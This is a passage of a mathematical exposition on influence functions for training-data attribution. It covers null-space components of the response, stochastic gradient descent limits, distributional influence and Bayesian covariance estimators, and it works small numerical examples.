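θ grows without limit, roughly as log t, and the lemma doesn't apply. We can still find the response. Training on L − εℓ_k multiplies the loss by 1 − ε, which only slows the run down, so θ at time t is what it would have been at time (1 − ε)t. Differentiating at ε = 0 gives r = −t·dθ/dt = −t/(1 + e^θ). For the formula, the gradient is −1/(1 + e^θ) and the Hessian is e^θ/(1 + e^θ)², so H⁻¹∇ℓ_k = −(1 + e^(−θ)). Both tend to −1.

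| Time | θ | Response | Influence formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | −0.391 | −1.642 |
| 10 | 2.18 | −1.018 | −1.113 |
| 100 | 4.57 | −1.026 | −1.010 |
| 1,000 | 6.90 | −1.005 | −1.001 |

The lemma's conditions are therefore sufficient but not necessary. The agreement arises because the curvature and the example's gradient both decay as 1/t. The response equation becomes approximately dr/dt = −(r + 1)/t, whose fixed point is still r = −1. The pull toward that value weakens over time, but the response still converges to it because the integral of 1/t is infinite.

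The response and the formula also agree in the limit if a second example is added with the same label and twice the input. For the original example, both tend to −2, because its weight in the average is now ½. For the new one, which the model classifies more confidently, both tend to zero. It is unclear whether this agreement extends to deep networks. Do, Jentzen and Kuckuck (2026), in *On the gradient conjecture at infinity*, prove that for a broad class of smooth networks, the direction of the parameter vector converges even if its length goes to infinity, but this doesn't establish that the response converges.

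In the one-example case, the shared limit of −1 also poorly predicts the effect of removing the example. Without its only example, the model stays at θ = 0, so at t = 1,000 removal changes θ by −6.90, and the gap keeps widening as training continues. With two identical copies of the example, removing one changes θ by about −0.69 in a long run, whereas the predicted change is −0.5.

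## The part of the response the formula omits

The lemma gives the limit of the response only in the column space of the limiting Hessian. The null-space component also converges, but the influence formula always sets it to zero, and its true limit can be any value.

Take L = ½θ₁² and ℓ_k = θ₁θ₂, and start gradient flow at (1, 2). Then θ₁ = e^(−t) and θ₂ stays at 2. The example's gradient is (θ₂, θ₁) = (2, e^(−t)), so the response equation separates into

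dr₁/dt = −r₁ + 2 and dr₂/dt = e^(−t).

The solution is r(t) = (1 − e^(−t))(2, 1), which tends to (2, 1). At the end of the run, the example's gradient is (2, 0) and the Hessian has a 1 in its top left corner and zeros elsewhere, so the formula gives (2, 0).

### A record of the path

The missing 1 is the integral of θ₁ over the whole run, which equals its starting value, θ₁(0). As in the earlier runs from (1, 0) and (5, 0), the component depends on where training started. For any loss that meets the lemma's conditions, integrating the null-space part of the response equation gives the missing component as

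the integral over all times of (I − P)(g(t) − H(t)r(t)).

During the run, g(t) contributes whenever the example's gradient points partly along the final flat directions, and H(t)r(t) contributes when the Hessian still mixes the curved and flat directions. Both contributions stop once the run has converged.

At the limit, the response satisfies Hr = g, which here means r₁ = 2 with r₂ free. Vicol, Lorraine and colleagues study this ambiguity in *On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization* (2022), for problems in which one optimisation contains another. They call the pseudoinverse solution canonical because it is the shortest solution, but a training run does not generally tend to produce it.

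If a model fits all its data exactly, every example's gradient is zero at the end, and the missing component is the entire limiting response. Suppose a model predicts θ₁ for one example and θ₁θ₂ for another, and both labels are 0. With squared errors, L = ¼θ₁²(1 + θ₂²), and every point with θ₁ = 0 is a perfect fit. Let κ be the first example's weight divided by the second's. Dividing one gradient-flow equation by the other shows that ½θ₁² − κ log θ₂ − ½θ₂² stays constant during training. For a run from (1, 1) the constant is zero, so the run ends where θ₁ = 0 and

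κ log θ₂ + ½θ₂² = 0.

With equal weights, θ₂ ends at 0.753. Downweighting the second example makes κ = 1/(1 − 2ε), and differentiating the equation at ε = 0 gives a response of 0.273 for θ₂, while the influence formula gives zero. If we remove the second example, θ₂ stays at 1, so the true change is 0.247. The response predicts a change of 0.136, about half the true one.

### Two limits in a different order

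The lemma describes the limit of a derivative. To compare finished models, we would want the derivative of the limit, which doesn't exist in the first example.

For a fixed ε > 0, that example's perturbed loss, ½θ₁² − εθ₁θ₂, has no minimum. Runs on it drift away like those in the earlier example with ℓ_k = θ₁ + θ₁θ₂. Once θ₁ is close to εθ₂, θ₂ increases at a rate of about ε²θ₂. The table shows the change in θ₂ caused by the downweighting, divided by ε.

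| Time | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.001 | Limit as ε → 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.95 | 1.18 | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 36.0 | 3.00 | 1.20 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 415,000 | 22.1 | 3.00 | 1.00 |

The values approach 1, the null-space component of the response, along each row and grow without limit down each column. The entries are close to 1 + 2εt while εt is small.

### How downweighting tilts a valley

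This drift has a general cause. Consider a point on a minimum manifold where the example's gradient is g. After downweighting, the parameters can move by a small step s in the column space, which changes the loss by about ½s·Hs − εg·s. The best step is s = εH⁺g, and it lowers the loss by ½ε²g·H⁺g. Up to terms of order ε³, the height of the valley floor is therefore

L − εℓ_k − ½ε²g·H⁺g.

L is constant along the floor, and so is ℓ_k if the column-space condition holds all along it, because the gradient of ℓ_k then has no component in that direction. But g·H⁺g can still vary. In the first example it equals θ₂², so the floor slopes down toward larger θ₂. Mlodozeniec and colleagues remark that this quantity must be constant along the valley for downweighting to preserve the valley's symmetry at order ε².

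The circular valley in Arbel and Mairal's Mexican hat can tilt in the same way. A simple formula for such a hat is L = ¼(ρ² − 1)², where ρ is the distance from the origin and the minima form a circle of radius 1. The table compares the effects of downweighting three examples by a small ε > 0.

| Example's loss | Effect on the valley | Response of a typical run | End point of a typical perturbed run |
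|---|---|---|---|
| ½ρ² | Radius becomes √(1 + ε) | Converges | Close to the original one |
| θ₁(ρ² − 1) | Floor tilts at order ε² | Converges | Near (1, 0) or (−1, 0) |
| θ₁ | Floor tilts at order ε | Grows without limit | Near (1, 0) |

With ℓ_k = θ₁, a run that used to end at (0, 1) moves a quarter of the way round the circle, however small ε is. The column-space condition excludes this case because the example's gradient points along the valley. It allows ℓ_k = θ₁(ρ² − 1), whose gradient on the circle always points toward or away from the centre. In that case the response converges even though the end point jumps.

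### When the limits can be exchanged

Arbel and Mairal prove that the derivative of the limit equals the limit of the derivative if the valley keeps its shape, which is their parametric Morse–Bott property from the previous section. The column-space condition then holds at every point with zero gradient.

The proof first finds coordinates, varying smoothly with ε, in which the loss near the valley is a fixed quadratic plus a constant that depends only on ε. The Łojasiewicz inequality with exponent ½ therefore holds with the same constant for all small ε. As a result, runs with slightly different weights end near each other, and both the parameters and their derivatives converge at an exponential rate that doesn't depend on ε. Because the derivatives converge uniformly, a standard calculus theorem allows the limit and the derivative to be exchanged. In the drifting example, the derivative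 at any nonzero ε eventually grows exponentially, so the theorem doesn't apply.

The theorem also requires the loss to go to infinity far from the origin, so that the parameters can't diverge during training. Arbel and Mairal suggest ensuring this with a small penalty on large parameters. But this penalty can change the problem by turning a flat valley into isolated minima.

Even where the exchange is valid, the influence formula may be wrong about the null space. Adding ½ε²θ₂² to the perturbed loss in the first example levels the valley floor. The loss becomes ½(θ₁ − εθ₂)², which has a line of minima for every ε. (Downweighting an example can't add an ε² term, but the theorem allows the loss to depend on ε in other ways.) The new term has zero derivative with respect to ε at ε = 0, so the response is unchanged. A run from (1, 2) now moves in a straight line and stops at

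(1, 2) − ((1 − 2ε)/(1 + ε²))(1, −ε).

The derivative of this end point at ε = 0 is (2, 1), which is also the limit of the response. Levelling the floor therefore makes the limits agree, but their shared value differs from the formula's (2, 0). Ordinary downweighting can have the same effect. In the model that predicts θ₁ and θ₁θ₂, for example, the points with θ₁ = 0 remain minima for every ε below ½, and the end point's derivative is (0, 0.273).

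It is harder to know whether downweighting preserves the valleys of a real network. Near a minimum, it does if all the flat directions come from symmetries that L and ℓ_k share. *Bilevel gradient methods and the Morse parametric qualification condition* (Bolte, Lê and colleagues, 2025) studies the simpler case in which the Hessian is invertible at every point with zero gradient. It shows that losses with this property for every parameter value aren't typical, since arbitrarily small adjustments to a loss can't always create the property. For a typical loss built from polynomials, though, the property holds for almost all parameter values. This doesn't help much with influence functions, because the response is a derivative at exactly ε = 0, where the property can still fail. For example, the loss ½θ₁² − εθ₁θ₂ has an invertible Hessian for every ε except 0.

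### Starting from a minimum

The missing component is zero if gradient flow starts at a minimum that meets the lemma's conditions. The unperturbed run stays there, so the Hessian and the example's gradient remain equal to H and g. Since g lies in the column space of H, the response stays in that space and converges to H⁺g. In the first example, a run that starts at (0, 2) has θ₁(0) = 0, and its response tends to (2, 0). Arbel and Mairal's theorem covers this case.

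The influence formula therefore describes what happens if we take a finished model, slightly reduce an example's weight and continue training. Vicol and colleagues call this a warm start, and they call retraining from the original starting point a cold start. They find that this choice can strongly affect which solution an algorithm reaches. Data attribution questions are usually about cold starts. The null-space component is the difference between the warm-start and cold-start limiting responses.

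Gradient descent with step size η gives a discrete version of the warm start. After K steps from a minimum, the response is

η(g + (I − ηH)g + … + (I − ηH)^(K−1)g).

Vicol and colleagues explain that these are the first K terms of a standard series for H⁻¹g when H is invertible. If H has flat directions and g has no component along them, the sum converges to H⁺g for small enough η.

The limits can't be exchanged even with a warm start. For any fixed ε > 0, a run from (0, 2) on the first example's perturbed loss still drifts away because the valley floor slopes.

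### Models with no missing component

Mlodozeniec and colleagues remark, without proof, that the null-space component is zero throughout training for generalised linear models, such as linear and logistic regression. This is true because the gradient of each example's loss is a multiple of its input x_n. The flat directions, as the previous section showed, are those perpendicular to every input, so the column space is the span of the inputs. The response starts at zero and every term in its equation lies in that span, so the response stays in the span. The same argument works for random batches.

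The starting point still affects the trained parameters of such a model. Arbel and Mairal's synthetic experiment uses a quadratic loss with 1,000 parameters and 100 flat directions, and the outer variable changes the gradient of this loss by a constant vector. The end point of gradient flow keeps the starting point's component along the flat directions. This component is the same for every value of the outer variable, so it disappears from the end point's derivative with respect to that variable.

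For some nonlinear models, a conserved quantity has the same effect. Let the model's prediction be f = uv, with parameters u and v. Under gradient flow on any loss that depends only on f, u changes at a rate proportional to v, and v changes at the same multiple of u. Therefore u² − v² stays constant. Downweighting an example gives another loss that depends only on f, so runs with different ε but the same starting point all keep the same value of u² − v². Differentiating with respect to ε gives

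u·r_u − v·r_v = 0,

which means that the response is perpendicular to (u, −v). At a minimum where f is not zero, that is the flat direction, so the null-space component must tend to zero.

Suppose the labels are 1 and 3, the loss is half the squared error, and training starts at (2, −1). The best prediction is 2, and u² − v² stays at 3, so the run ends at (2, 1). At that point, the Hessian has rows (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the gradient of the loss on the label 3 is (−1, −2). The influence formula gives (−0.2, −0.4), which satisfies the conservation condition because 2 × (−0.2) − 1 × (−0.4) = 0, so it is the complete limiting response. The run follows a curve, and along the way its response has a component in the final flat direction, but the contributions to the integral cancel by the end.

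### The effect of the optimiser

Many optimisers multiply the gradient by a matrix M, called a preconditioner, before taking a step. If M is fixed, symmetric and positive definite, the response equation becomes

dr/dt = M(−H(θ(t))r + ∇ℓ_k(θ(t))).

Changing coordinates to M^(−1/2)θ turns the run into ordinary gradient flow, so the lemma applies there. In the original coordinates, Hr still tends to g, so the column-space part of r is still H⁺g at the point the run reaches, but the null-space part can change.

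In the first example, let M multiply the gradient's second entry by 3 and leave the first unchanged. The run doesn't change, because the second entry of ∇L is always zero. But dr₂/dt is now 3e^(−t), so the response tends to (2, 3) instead of (2, 1). A preconditioner that mixes the two entries can also move the run's end point. If M has rows (1, ½) and (½, 1), the run ends at (0, 1.5), and the response tends to (1.5, 1.5). The formula gives (1.5, 0) at that point, which is still correct in the column space.

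The result for generalised linear models also depends on plain gradient descent. Suppose a model's output depends only on θ₁ + θ₂, the Hessian has a 1 in every entry and the example's gradient is (2, 2). Plain gradient flow gives a response of (1, 1). With the first preconditioner, every update is a multiple of (1, 3), and the response tends to (½, 1½), which has a null-space component of (−½, ½). A warm start doesn't remove this component, because the updates are multiples of (1, 3) from any starting point.

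Adam adapts its preconditioner to past gradients, so downweighting an example also changes M. The response equation then has another term, in which the derivative of M multiplies ∇L. If that derivative stays bounded, the term vanishes as ∇L goes to zero, but before then it can still add to the null-space component. Arbel and Mairal use the same fact for preconditioners that depend on the parameters, because the gradient that multiplies the derivative of M is zero at a minimum.

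### Which measurements the component affects

The predicted change in a measurement depends on ∇m·r, which is the sum of ∇m·H⁺g and the dot product of ∇m with the null-space component of r. The second term can be nonzero only if ∇m also has a null-space component. In the first example, the formula gives the exact response of θ₁. For the measurement θ₁ + θ₂ it gives 2 instead of 3, and for θ₁ − 3θ₂ it gives 2 instead of −1, so the sign is also wrong.

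Flat directions from a symmetry of the network cause no such errors in its outputs, because moving along them leaves every output unchanged. In the model f = uv, a preconditioner that multiplies the gradient for v by 4 still takes the run from (2, −1) to (2, 1), but the response (r_u, r_v) becomes (−1/17, −8/17). The prediction's response is r_u + 2r_v, which is −1 with or without the preconditioner.

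Other flat directions may preserve the outputs only on particular inputs. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) studies a loss that measures how much a network's outputs on a fixed set of inputs differ from a trained network's. Directions where this loss has almost no curvature barely change those outputs, and they often make up a substantial fraction of the parameter dimensions. When a model trained with squared error fits its labels exactly, its training loss has the same form, with the training inputs as the fixed set. The null-space component then has no first-order effect on any training prediction, but it can change predictions for new inputs.

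The model that predicts θ₁ and θ₁θ₂ has this problem. Both training predictions are zero everywhere on the valley floor. If the prediction for a new input is θ₁ + θ₂, removing the second training example raises that prediction from 0.753 to 1, while the influence formula predicts no change. Testing only on training examples would not reveal the error. Whether the omitted component matters in practice therefore depends on the measurement m. For a small network trained on the Concrete dataset, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that ∇m lay almost entirely in the column space.

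## Random training and the distribution of trained models

Gradient flow is deterministic once the starting point is fixed. Real training takes finite steps on random batches, usually from a random starting point, so one dataset can produce many different models. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that a run's response can still approach the influence formula with random batches, though under stronger conditions than for gradient flow. They also argue that attribution methods should predict how removing an example changes the distribution of trained models, rather than a single model.

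### The limit for stochastic gradient descent

The theorem applies to the earlier recursion for the response, provided training draws each batch independently. Suppose the parameters approach the set of local minima. Under the theorem's conditions, the response then approaches H⁺∇ℓ_k plus a null-space component with probability one, where H and ∇ℓ_k belong to a minimum close to the current parameters. The parameters don't have to settle at a single point. They could keep drifting along a valley while the response follows the formula's value from place to place. The null-space component may not settle either, whereas under gradient flow it has a limit. (In Mlodozeniec and colleagues' scaling the limit should be H⁺∇ℓ_k/N, but the published theorem omits the factor of 1/N.)

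We can follow training by hand when θ estimates the mean of 1, 2 and 9, each batch is one number, and the step size at step t is 1/(t + 1), counting from 0. Each step then sets θ to the average of all the numbers drawn so far, which tends to 4. The response r is also a running average, whose term for step t is 3(θ_t − 9) if that step draws the 9 and 0 otherwise. Since the 9 is drawn a third of the time and θ_t tends to 4, r tends to 4 − 9 = −5, as the influence formula predicts.

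The general proof treats the gradient of a batch as the full gradient plus an error that is zero on average. It measures time by adding up the step sizes, so that time on the noisy run matches time on the gradient flow. Over a window of fixed length, the errors add up to a random displacement whose variance is at most a constant times the sum of η_t² over the window. If the sum of η_t² over all steps is finite, this variance tends to zero as the window moves later in training. Late in training, the noisy run therefore stays close to a gradient flow that starts where the run is at the beginning of the window.

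The noisy run and the flow could separate again over a longer stretch, so the proof keeps restarting the flow from the noisy run's latest position. By the gradient-flow lemma, the response of each restarted flow approaches the formula. For any late training step, we can choose a restart early enough that the flow's response is already close to the formula, but recent enough that the noisy run is still close to the flow.

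### What the theorem assumes

The step sizes must shrink so that their sum is infinite but the sum of their squares is finite. Steps proportional to 1/t meet both conditions. Constant steps and steps proportional to 1/√t don't, because the sum of their squares is infinite. With a constant step size of 0.1, the response in the example keeps fluctuating around −5 with a standard deviation of 1.34. A step size of 0.01 reduces the standard deviation to 0.40. The average is exactly −5 only because the loss is quadratic; with other losses, the fluctuations of θ around the minimum can also shift the average.

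For a single example in a large dataset, the fluctuations are much larger. If one batch in a thousand contains the example, each appearance adds a large amount to the response, which then decays until the example comes up again. When the step size times the curvature is 0.01, the standard deviation of the response is about √5, or 2.2, times its average. The final parameters really do depend more on an example that the run has just used, so this variation isn't a numerical error.

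The theorem also assumes that the parameters and the response stay bounded. This rules out one of the main ways the formula can fail, which is for the response to grow without limit. The earlier proof for gradient flow derived a bound on the response from the speed of convergence, but Mlodozeniec and colleagues assume the bound for random batches. They need it to control the noise, because each random batch Hessian multiplies the current response, so a larger response means larger errors. They also need it for the restarts, because each restart begins with the response the run has reached, and a large initial error takes longer to decay.

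Other conditions that the lemma imposes at one end point now apply across all the local minima. The example's gradient must lie in the column space of the Hessian at each minimum, and a single positive number must bound the Hessian's nonzero eigenvalues from below at all the minima. The earlier model that predicts fg when the correct answer is 0 fails the second condition, because its minima are the two axes and the curvature at (f, 0) is f², which gets arbitrarily small near the origin. A single gradient-flow run that ends at (√c, 0) still satisfies the lemma.

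Finally, gradient flow must converge at a uniform rate from every point in some neighbourhood of the minima, with a common bound on the remaining distance integrated over time. The rate must be uniform because the noise keeps moving the run from one path to another. Mlodozeniec and colleagues require the neighbourhood to be compact, so the set of minima must be bounded. Read literally, this rules out the line θ₁ + θ₂ = 0 and the curve uv = 2, which both extend to infinity. But the theorem already assumes that the run stays in a bounded region, so imposing the condition only on the minima in that region would probably be enough.

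Most training runs also go through the data in shuffled passes instead of drawing each batch independently, and many use momentum or Adam. The theorem covers neither practice, so its relevance to a real run of finite length has to be tested empirically.

### A test on concrete

Mlodozeniec and colleagues tested the prediction on the UCI Concrete dataset, where the task is to predict the strength of about a thousand concrete samples from eight measured properties. Their network had two hidden layers of 64 units and 4,801 parameters, few enough to compute and invert the Hessian exactly. They trained it for 580 steps with batches of 32, a momentum of 0.9 and slight weight decay. The step size rose during the first tenth of the run, and they don't mention lowering it afterwards.

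The researchers measured the network's outputs on 103 test points. At different times in training, they predicted the change in each output with unrolled differentiation and with the influence function, and correlated the two sets of predictions. The correlation reached about 0.9 late in training. It was higher with smaller step sizes, as we would expect if smaller steps bring the run closer to gradient flow.

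The researchers also tested the null-space component by projecting the unrolled response onto the column space of the Hessian, which removes that component. The correlations hardly changed. The measurement gradients lay almost entirely in the column space. The researchers counted any eigenvalue below a ten-thousandth of the largest as zero, so the projection also removed some slightly curved directions.

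This is encouraging evidence for the theorem's main prediction, especially since the run used momentum and didn't meet the condition on step sizes. But it compares two predictions without checking either against retraining, so both could be wrong about the effect of removing an example. Like the linear datamodelling score, a correlation doesn't measure the overall size of the predicted changes. A correlation of 0.9 also leaves about a fifth of the variance unexplained.

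Results from one small regression task are weak evidence about large models. The Hessians of language models have substantial negative eigenvalues, and nobody can invert them exactly. The null-space finding may be particularly hard to transfer because the 103 test points came from the same dataset as the training examples, so they may not show how the component affects unusual inputs.

### Influence on a distribution

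Classical attribution treats the trained model as a function of the data. With random training, the data determine only a probability distribution over trained models, and each run draws one model from it. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, had already taken a related view, treating attribution scores as random variables because they are sensitive to a model's starting point. Mlodozeniec and colleagues apply the idea to the measurement m that attribution tries to predict. They define the distributional influence of example k as the difference between the distributions of m with and without the example in training.

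The definition leaves open how to measure the difference. Let X be the measurement after training on all the data and Y the measurement after training without example k. Mlodozeniec and colleagues propose three versions:

- Mean influence is the mean of X minus the mean of Y.
- Variance influence is the variance of Y minus the variance of X, so it is positive if removing the example makes the result of training less predictable.
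- Wasserstein influence is the smallest root-mean-square distance by which we would have to move the values of X to turn their distribution into that of Y.

We can estimate all of them without retraining. We train several models on the full data with different random seeds, add the predicted change (1/N)∇m·r to each model's output, and compare the outputs before and after. Here is an invented example with three seeds.

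| Seed | Output with all the data | Predicted change | Predicted output without the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

The mean influence is zero because both averages are 2. The variance rises from 2/3 to 8/3, so the variance influence is 2. To find the Wasserstein distance between two equally large sets of numbers, we sort both and pair them in order. The paired numbers differ by 1, 0 and 1, and the Wasserstein distance is the root mean square of these differences, 0.82.

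If S is the predicted change in the output X, the variance influence is 2Cov(X, S) + Var(S). In a large dataset S is small, so the first term usually dominates. An example therefore affects the variance mainly if its effect on the output is correlated with the output across seeds. In the table, removing the example lowers the lowest output and raises the highest.

Real rankings differ in the same way. In a regression with one input, removing the point with the largest Wasserstein influence shifted the mean prediction at a test location only modestly but made the predictions much more uncertain. Removing a different point changed the mean most. Mlodozeniec and colleagues also retrained networks on Concrete and MNIST after removing random tenths of the data, and ranked 20 such removals by each kind of influence. The top two by absolute mean influence and the top two by Wasserstein influence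 overlapped by 47% on Concrete and 54% on MNIST. For mean and variance influence, the overlaps were 8% and 11%, about the 10% expected by chance. Some of this disagreement could be noise, because they used 50 seeds per subset, and a variance estimated from 50 normally distributed values has a standard error of about 20%.

### Does the influence formula predict the distribution?

Mlodozeniec and colleagues describe influence functions as "secretly distributional". They reason that if each run's response approaches the formula, then shifting every trained model by H⁺∇ℓ_k/N gives an approximate sample of the models that training without example k would produce.

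The theorem alone doesn't justify this step, because it describes each run separately, and the average of the runs' limiting responses can differ from the limit of their average response. Take the earlier loss ¼(θ² − 1)², with valleys at −1 and 1 and a hump at 0, and an example whose gradient is 1 everywhere. Suppose gradient flow starts from a random point spread evenly between −½ and ½. With probability one, a run's response tends to ½. But downweighting the example by ε also moves the top of the hump from 0 to about −ε, so runs that start between −ε and 0 now end near 1 instead of near −1. These runs are a share ε of the total and each moves by about 2, which adds about 2ε to the mean end point. Together with the shift of about 0.5ε within each valley, the mean changes by about 2.5ε, five times what the influence function predicts.

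For a long but finite run, the exact average of the unrolled responses would be close to 2.5. Most of that average would come from the few runs that start very close to the hump and have very large responses. A sample of 50 runs could easily contain none of them. The influence formula can therefore be correct for the typical run but not capture how an example changes the odds of reaching each valley.

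Experiments partly support the theory's distributional interpretation. Mlodozeniec and colleagues trained 50 larger networks on Concrete and used unrolled differentiation to predict the distribution of outputs after removing a random tenth of the training data. The outputs of networks retrained without that data were closer to this prediction than to the original distribution, both in their means and in Wasserstein distance. However, when they compared several methods on Concrete and MNIST, only unrolled differentiation captured changes in variance well. The influence functions did not, so the interpretation currently has more support for means than for spreads.

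### Removing images from CIFAR-10

If influence functions predict averages over many runs better than they predict any particular run, averaging their scores should also help in practice. Mlodozeniec and colleagues tested this by removing harmful training examples to try to improve an image classifier. They trained ten vision transformers, each with a different random seed, on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and computed influence scores using EK-FAC, a structured approximation to the Hessian.

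In the fixed-seed version, they chose for each model the 5,000 images whose removal should most reduce that model's validation loss, then retrained it without those images, using its original seed. In the distributional version, they averaged the predictions over the ten models, chose one set of 5,000 images and retrained all ten models without it. The baseline was the ten models trained on all the data.

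Both versions raised the average test accuracy above the baseline, and the shared set raised it further. The validation losses followed the same pattern. Mlodozeniec and colleagues plot the individual models' accuracies and their averages but don't give numerical values.

They argue that if influence functions could perfectly predict what would happen to a particular run, a set chosen for that run would do at least as well as a shared one. The argument is sound, and there are good reasons why predictions for a particular run might fail. Training can be chaotic, so a small change in the data may lead to a different region of parameter space even when the seed is the same. If the batch size is fixed, removing a few examples also changes the step at which each remaining example appears.

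But averaging would help even if influence functions gave real information about each run, because it also reduces noise in the scores. Suppose an example's true effect varies between seeds with a variance of 1, and each score has an independent error with a variance of 4. A model's own score then predicts the effect on that model with a mean squared error of 4. The average of all ten scores has a mean squared error of 1.3, with 0.9 from variation between seeds and 0.4 from score errors, so it predicts better even though it ignores most of what is particular to the run. The experiment is therefore good evidence for averaging over seeds, but much weaker evidence that influence functions correctly describe the distribution of trained models.

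### Low-temperature Boltzmann distributions

Mlodozeniec and colleagues offer a second justification that doesn't refer to a training path at all. It assumes that the trained parameters follow a Boltzmann distribution, whose density at θ is proportional to

e^(−β(L(θ) − εℓ_k(θ))).

β is an inverse temperature. At low temperatures, when β is large, almost all the probability lies close to the global minima of the loss. Langevin dynamics, a version of gradient descent that adds Gaussian noise to each step, produces this distribution in the long run. The distribution is only a model of ordinary training, where the noise comes from differences between examples and runs don't last long enough to visit every minimum.

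Suppose we draw parameters from the distribution for ε = 0 and move each draw from θ to θ + εr(θ). We want the r that brings the distribution of the moved points closest to the distribution for the downweighted loss. The measure of difference in the theorem is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (the average logarithm of the ratio between two densities) divided by β. As β grows, this quantity tends to the average excess loss, which is the average of L − εℓ_k at the moved points minus the minimum of L − εℓ_k.

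At a minimum with Hessian H and example gradient g, a shift of εr changes L − εℓ_k by

ε²(½r·Hr − g·r),

up to terms of order ε³. As in the earlier calculation of the valley floor's height, this is smallest when r = H⁺g, and the loss doesn't have to be convex.

The assumptions are stronger than this short calculation suggests. The first three derivatives of every example's loss must be bounded, and squared error violates this far from the minimum. The nonzero eigenvalues of the Hessian must stay away from zero across the global minima, and the example's loss must be the same at all of these minima. The loss must also reach its lowest value, and the density must have a finite integral. Together with the bounded derivatives, the finite integral implies that the set of global minima is bounded, because the integral over an infinitely long valley would be infinite.

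The published theorem wrongly ranks the influence formula above every other choice of r. Adding any null-space vector to H⁺g leaves the expression in brackets unchanged, so the comparison depends on terms of order ε³, and another choice can give a lower average loss. This happens in the circular valley of the Mexican hat. With ℓ_k = θ₁(ρ² − 1), downweighting tilts the valley floor toward (1, 0) and (−1, 0), but the influence formula moves every point straight toward or away from the centre. Also sliding the point at angle φ around the circle by −ε sin 2φ moves it down the tilted floor and lowers the average loss by a further ε³/2, up to terms of order ε⁴. (The hat's derivatives are unbounded, but we could bound them by changing the losses far from the circle, without affecting the result.) The Boltzmann argument, like the limit for training runs, therefore determines the response only in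 the column space.

Closeness is also a weak condition here because the divergence is divided by β. In the same example, for a small positive ε, the true low-temperature distribution is concentrated near two points, but the one predicted by the influence formula is still spread around a ring. The average excess loss is only about ε²/2, but the divergence before dividing by β goes to infinity as β does.

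### Replacing the inverse Hessian with a covariance

If we keep the temperature above zero, we have a distribution over parameters and can measure how the average of m under it responds to a change in an example's weight. Statisticians have used this quantity under the name Bayesian infinitesimal jackknife. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to individual trained networks.

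Let the density of θ be proportional to a fixed prior density times e^(−(ℓ_1 + … + ℓ_N) + sℓ_k), where s = 0 keeps example k and s = 1 removes it. When each loss is a negative log-likelihood, this is a Bayesian posterior. Differentiating the average of m at s = 0 gives the average of mℓ_k minus the product of their averages. This is their covariance:

d(average of m)/ds = Cov(m, ℓ_k).

Kreer and colleagues increase the example's weight instead of reducing it, so their formula has a minus sign. If parameter settings that fit example k badly also tend to have a high m, reducing k's weight raises the average of m. The formula contains no Hessian, but the shape of the loss still determines how far the parameters spread in each direction.

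When the Hessian H is invertible, the posterior for a large dataset is approximately a normal distribution with covariance matrix H⁻¹/N. If we also replace m and ℓ_k with straight lines, their covariance is

(1/N)∇mᵀH⁻¹∇ℓ_k,

which is the influence function's prediction for removing the example. For the numbers 1, 2 and 9 with a flat prior, the posterior is normal with mean 4 and variance 1/3. The covariance between θ and the loss on the 9 is exactly −5/3, the same as the influence function's prediction.

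The covariance also includes the higher-order terms that the classical formula omits. When the measurement is the loss on a test value of 3, the classical prediction is −1.67 and the covariance is −1.61, but removing the 9 raises the posterior average of this loss by 0.71. The covariance is still a derivative at s = 0, so, like the classical formula, it can fail to predict the effect of a full removal.

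The covariance formula is more useful when the Hessian is singular. For example, if the average loss is θ⁴/4, with ℓ_k = θ²/2 and m = θ², the curvature of the average loss and the gradients of ℓ_k and m are all zero at the minimum, so the pseudoinverse formula predicts no change in m. With a flat prior, the covariance between ℓ_k and m is about 0.27/N, which correctly reflects that reducing the example's weight lets θ spread further from zero.

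### Sampling around one trained model

A neural network's posterior covers far more parameter settings than anyone can sample, and users usually want to know about the particular model they trained. Kreer and colleagues therefore replace the prior with a normal distribution centred on the trained parameters θ̂. This adds the penalty ½γ‖θ − θ̂‖² to the summed loss, where a larger γ keeps the samples closer to θ̂. In the quadratic case, the penalty has the same effect as adding γ/N to every eigenvalue of H before inverting it, and this term goes to zero as N grows.

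The local covariance depends only on θ̂ and the losses around it, so it can't recover the part of the response that depends on the path of training. In the earlier example with L = ½θ₁² and ℓ_k = θ₁θ₂, the run from (1, 2) ends at (0, 2) with a response of 1 along θ₂, but the covariance between θ₂ and ℓ_k around (0, 2) is zero.

To draw the samples, Kreer and colleagues use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. Starting from the trained model, each step moves the parameters by

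−½η × (the estimated gradient of the summed loss + γ(θ − θ̂))

and adds normally distributed noise with variance η in each coordinate. The gradient estimate comes from a random batch, and a further setting, the inverse temperature, can rescale it. They run several such chains. At each draw they record the loss on every training example and every test question of interest, and at the end they compute the covariances between the recorded losses. This requires only ordinary evaluations of the model, so it works for any differentiable architecture. EK-FAC, in contrast, covers only certain types of layer.

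Sampling also introduces errors. With 2,000 independent draws, two unrelated losses would typically show a correlation of about 0.02 by chance, and successive draws from a chain aren't independent. More draws reduce this error, but they don't fix chains that fail to explore the distribution properly. The standard guarantees for Langevin sampling may not hold for neural networks. Kreer and colleagues also have no rigorous way to choose γ or the inverse temperature. Different values define different posteriors, so the choice changes the quantity being estimated.

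A retraining test used a residual network with about two million parameters on CIFAR-10, and the whole experiment was repeated five times. The covariance method matched EK-FAC on the linear datamodelling score. It did slightly worse with larger sets of training examples, though within the margin of error, and slightly better with smaller ones. Both methods beat TRAK and a simple comparison of gradients. EK-FAC was about five times faster than the covariance method on this small network.

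The results on language models are less conclusive. When Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 14 million parameters, their method scored below EK-FAC, which they attribute to the difficulty of sampling. For larger models, they compared the computation required but didn't retrain. On the largest models, their method scored 400 text sequences against 18 test questions in about a hundredth of the time EK-FAC took, but EK-FAC's large initial computation matters less when there are many questions. On a model with 2.8 billion parameters, the strongest correlations linked words to their translations and synonyms, such as "She" with the French "elle". These links are plausible, but they don't show that removing one text would change the model's predictions on the other. In slides for a 2026 conference, Kreer and colleagues list the choice of settings among the method's limitations, along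 with its current scale of about three billion parameters and 50 million tokens.

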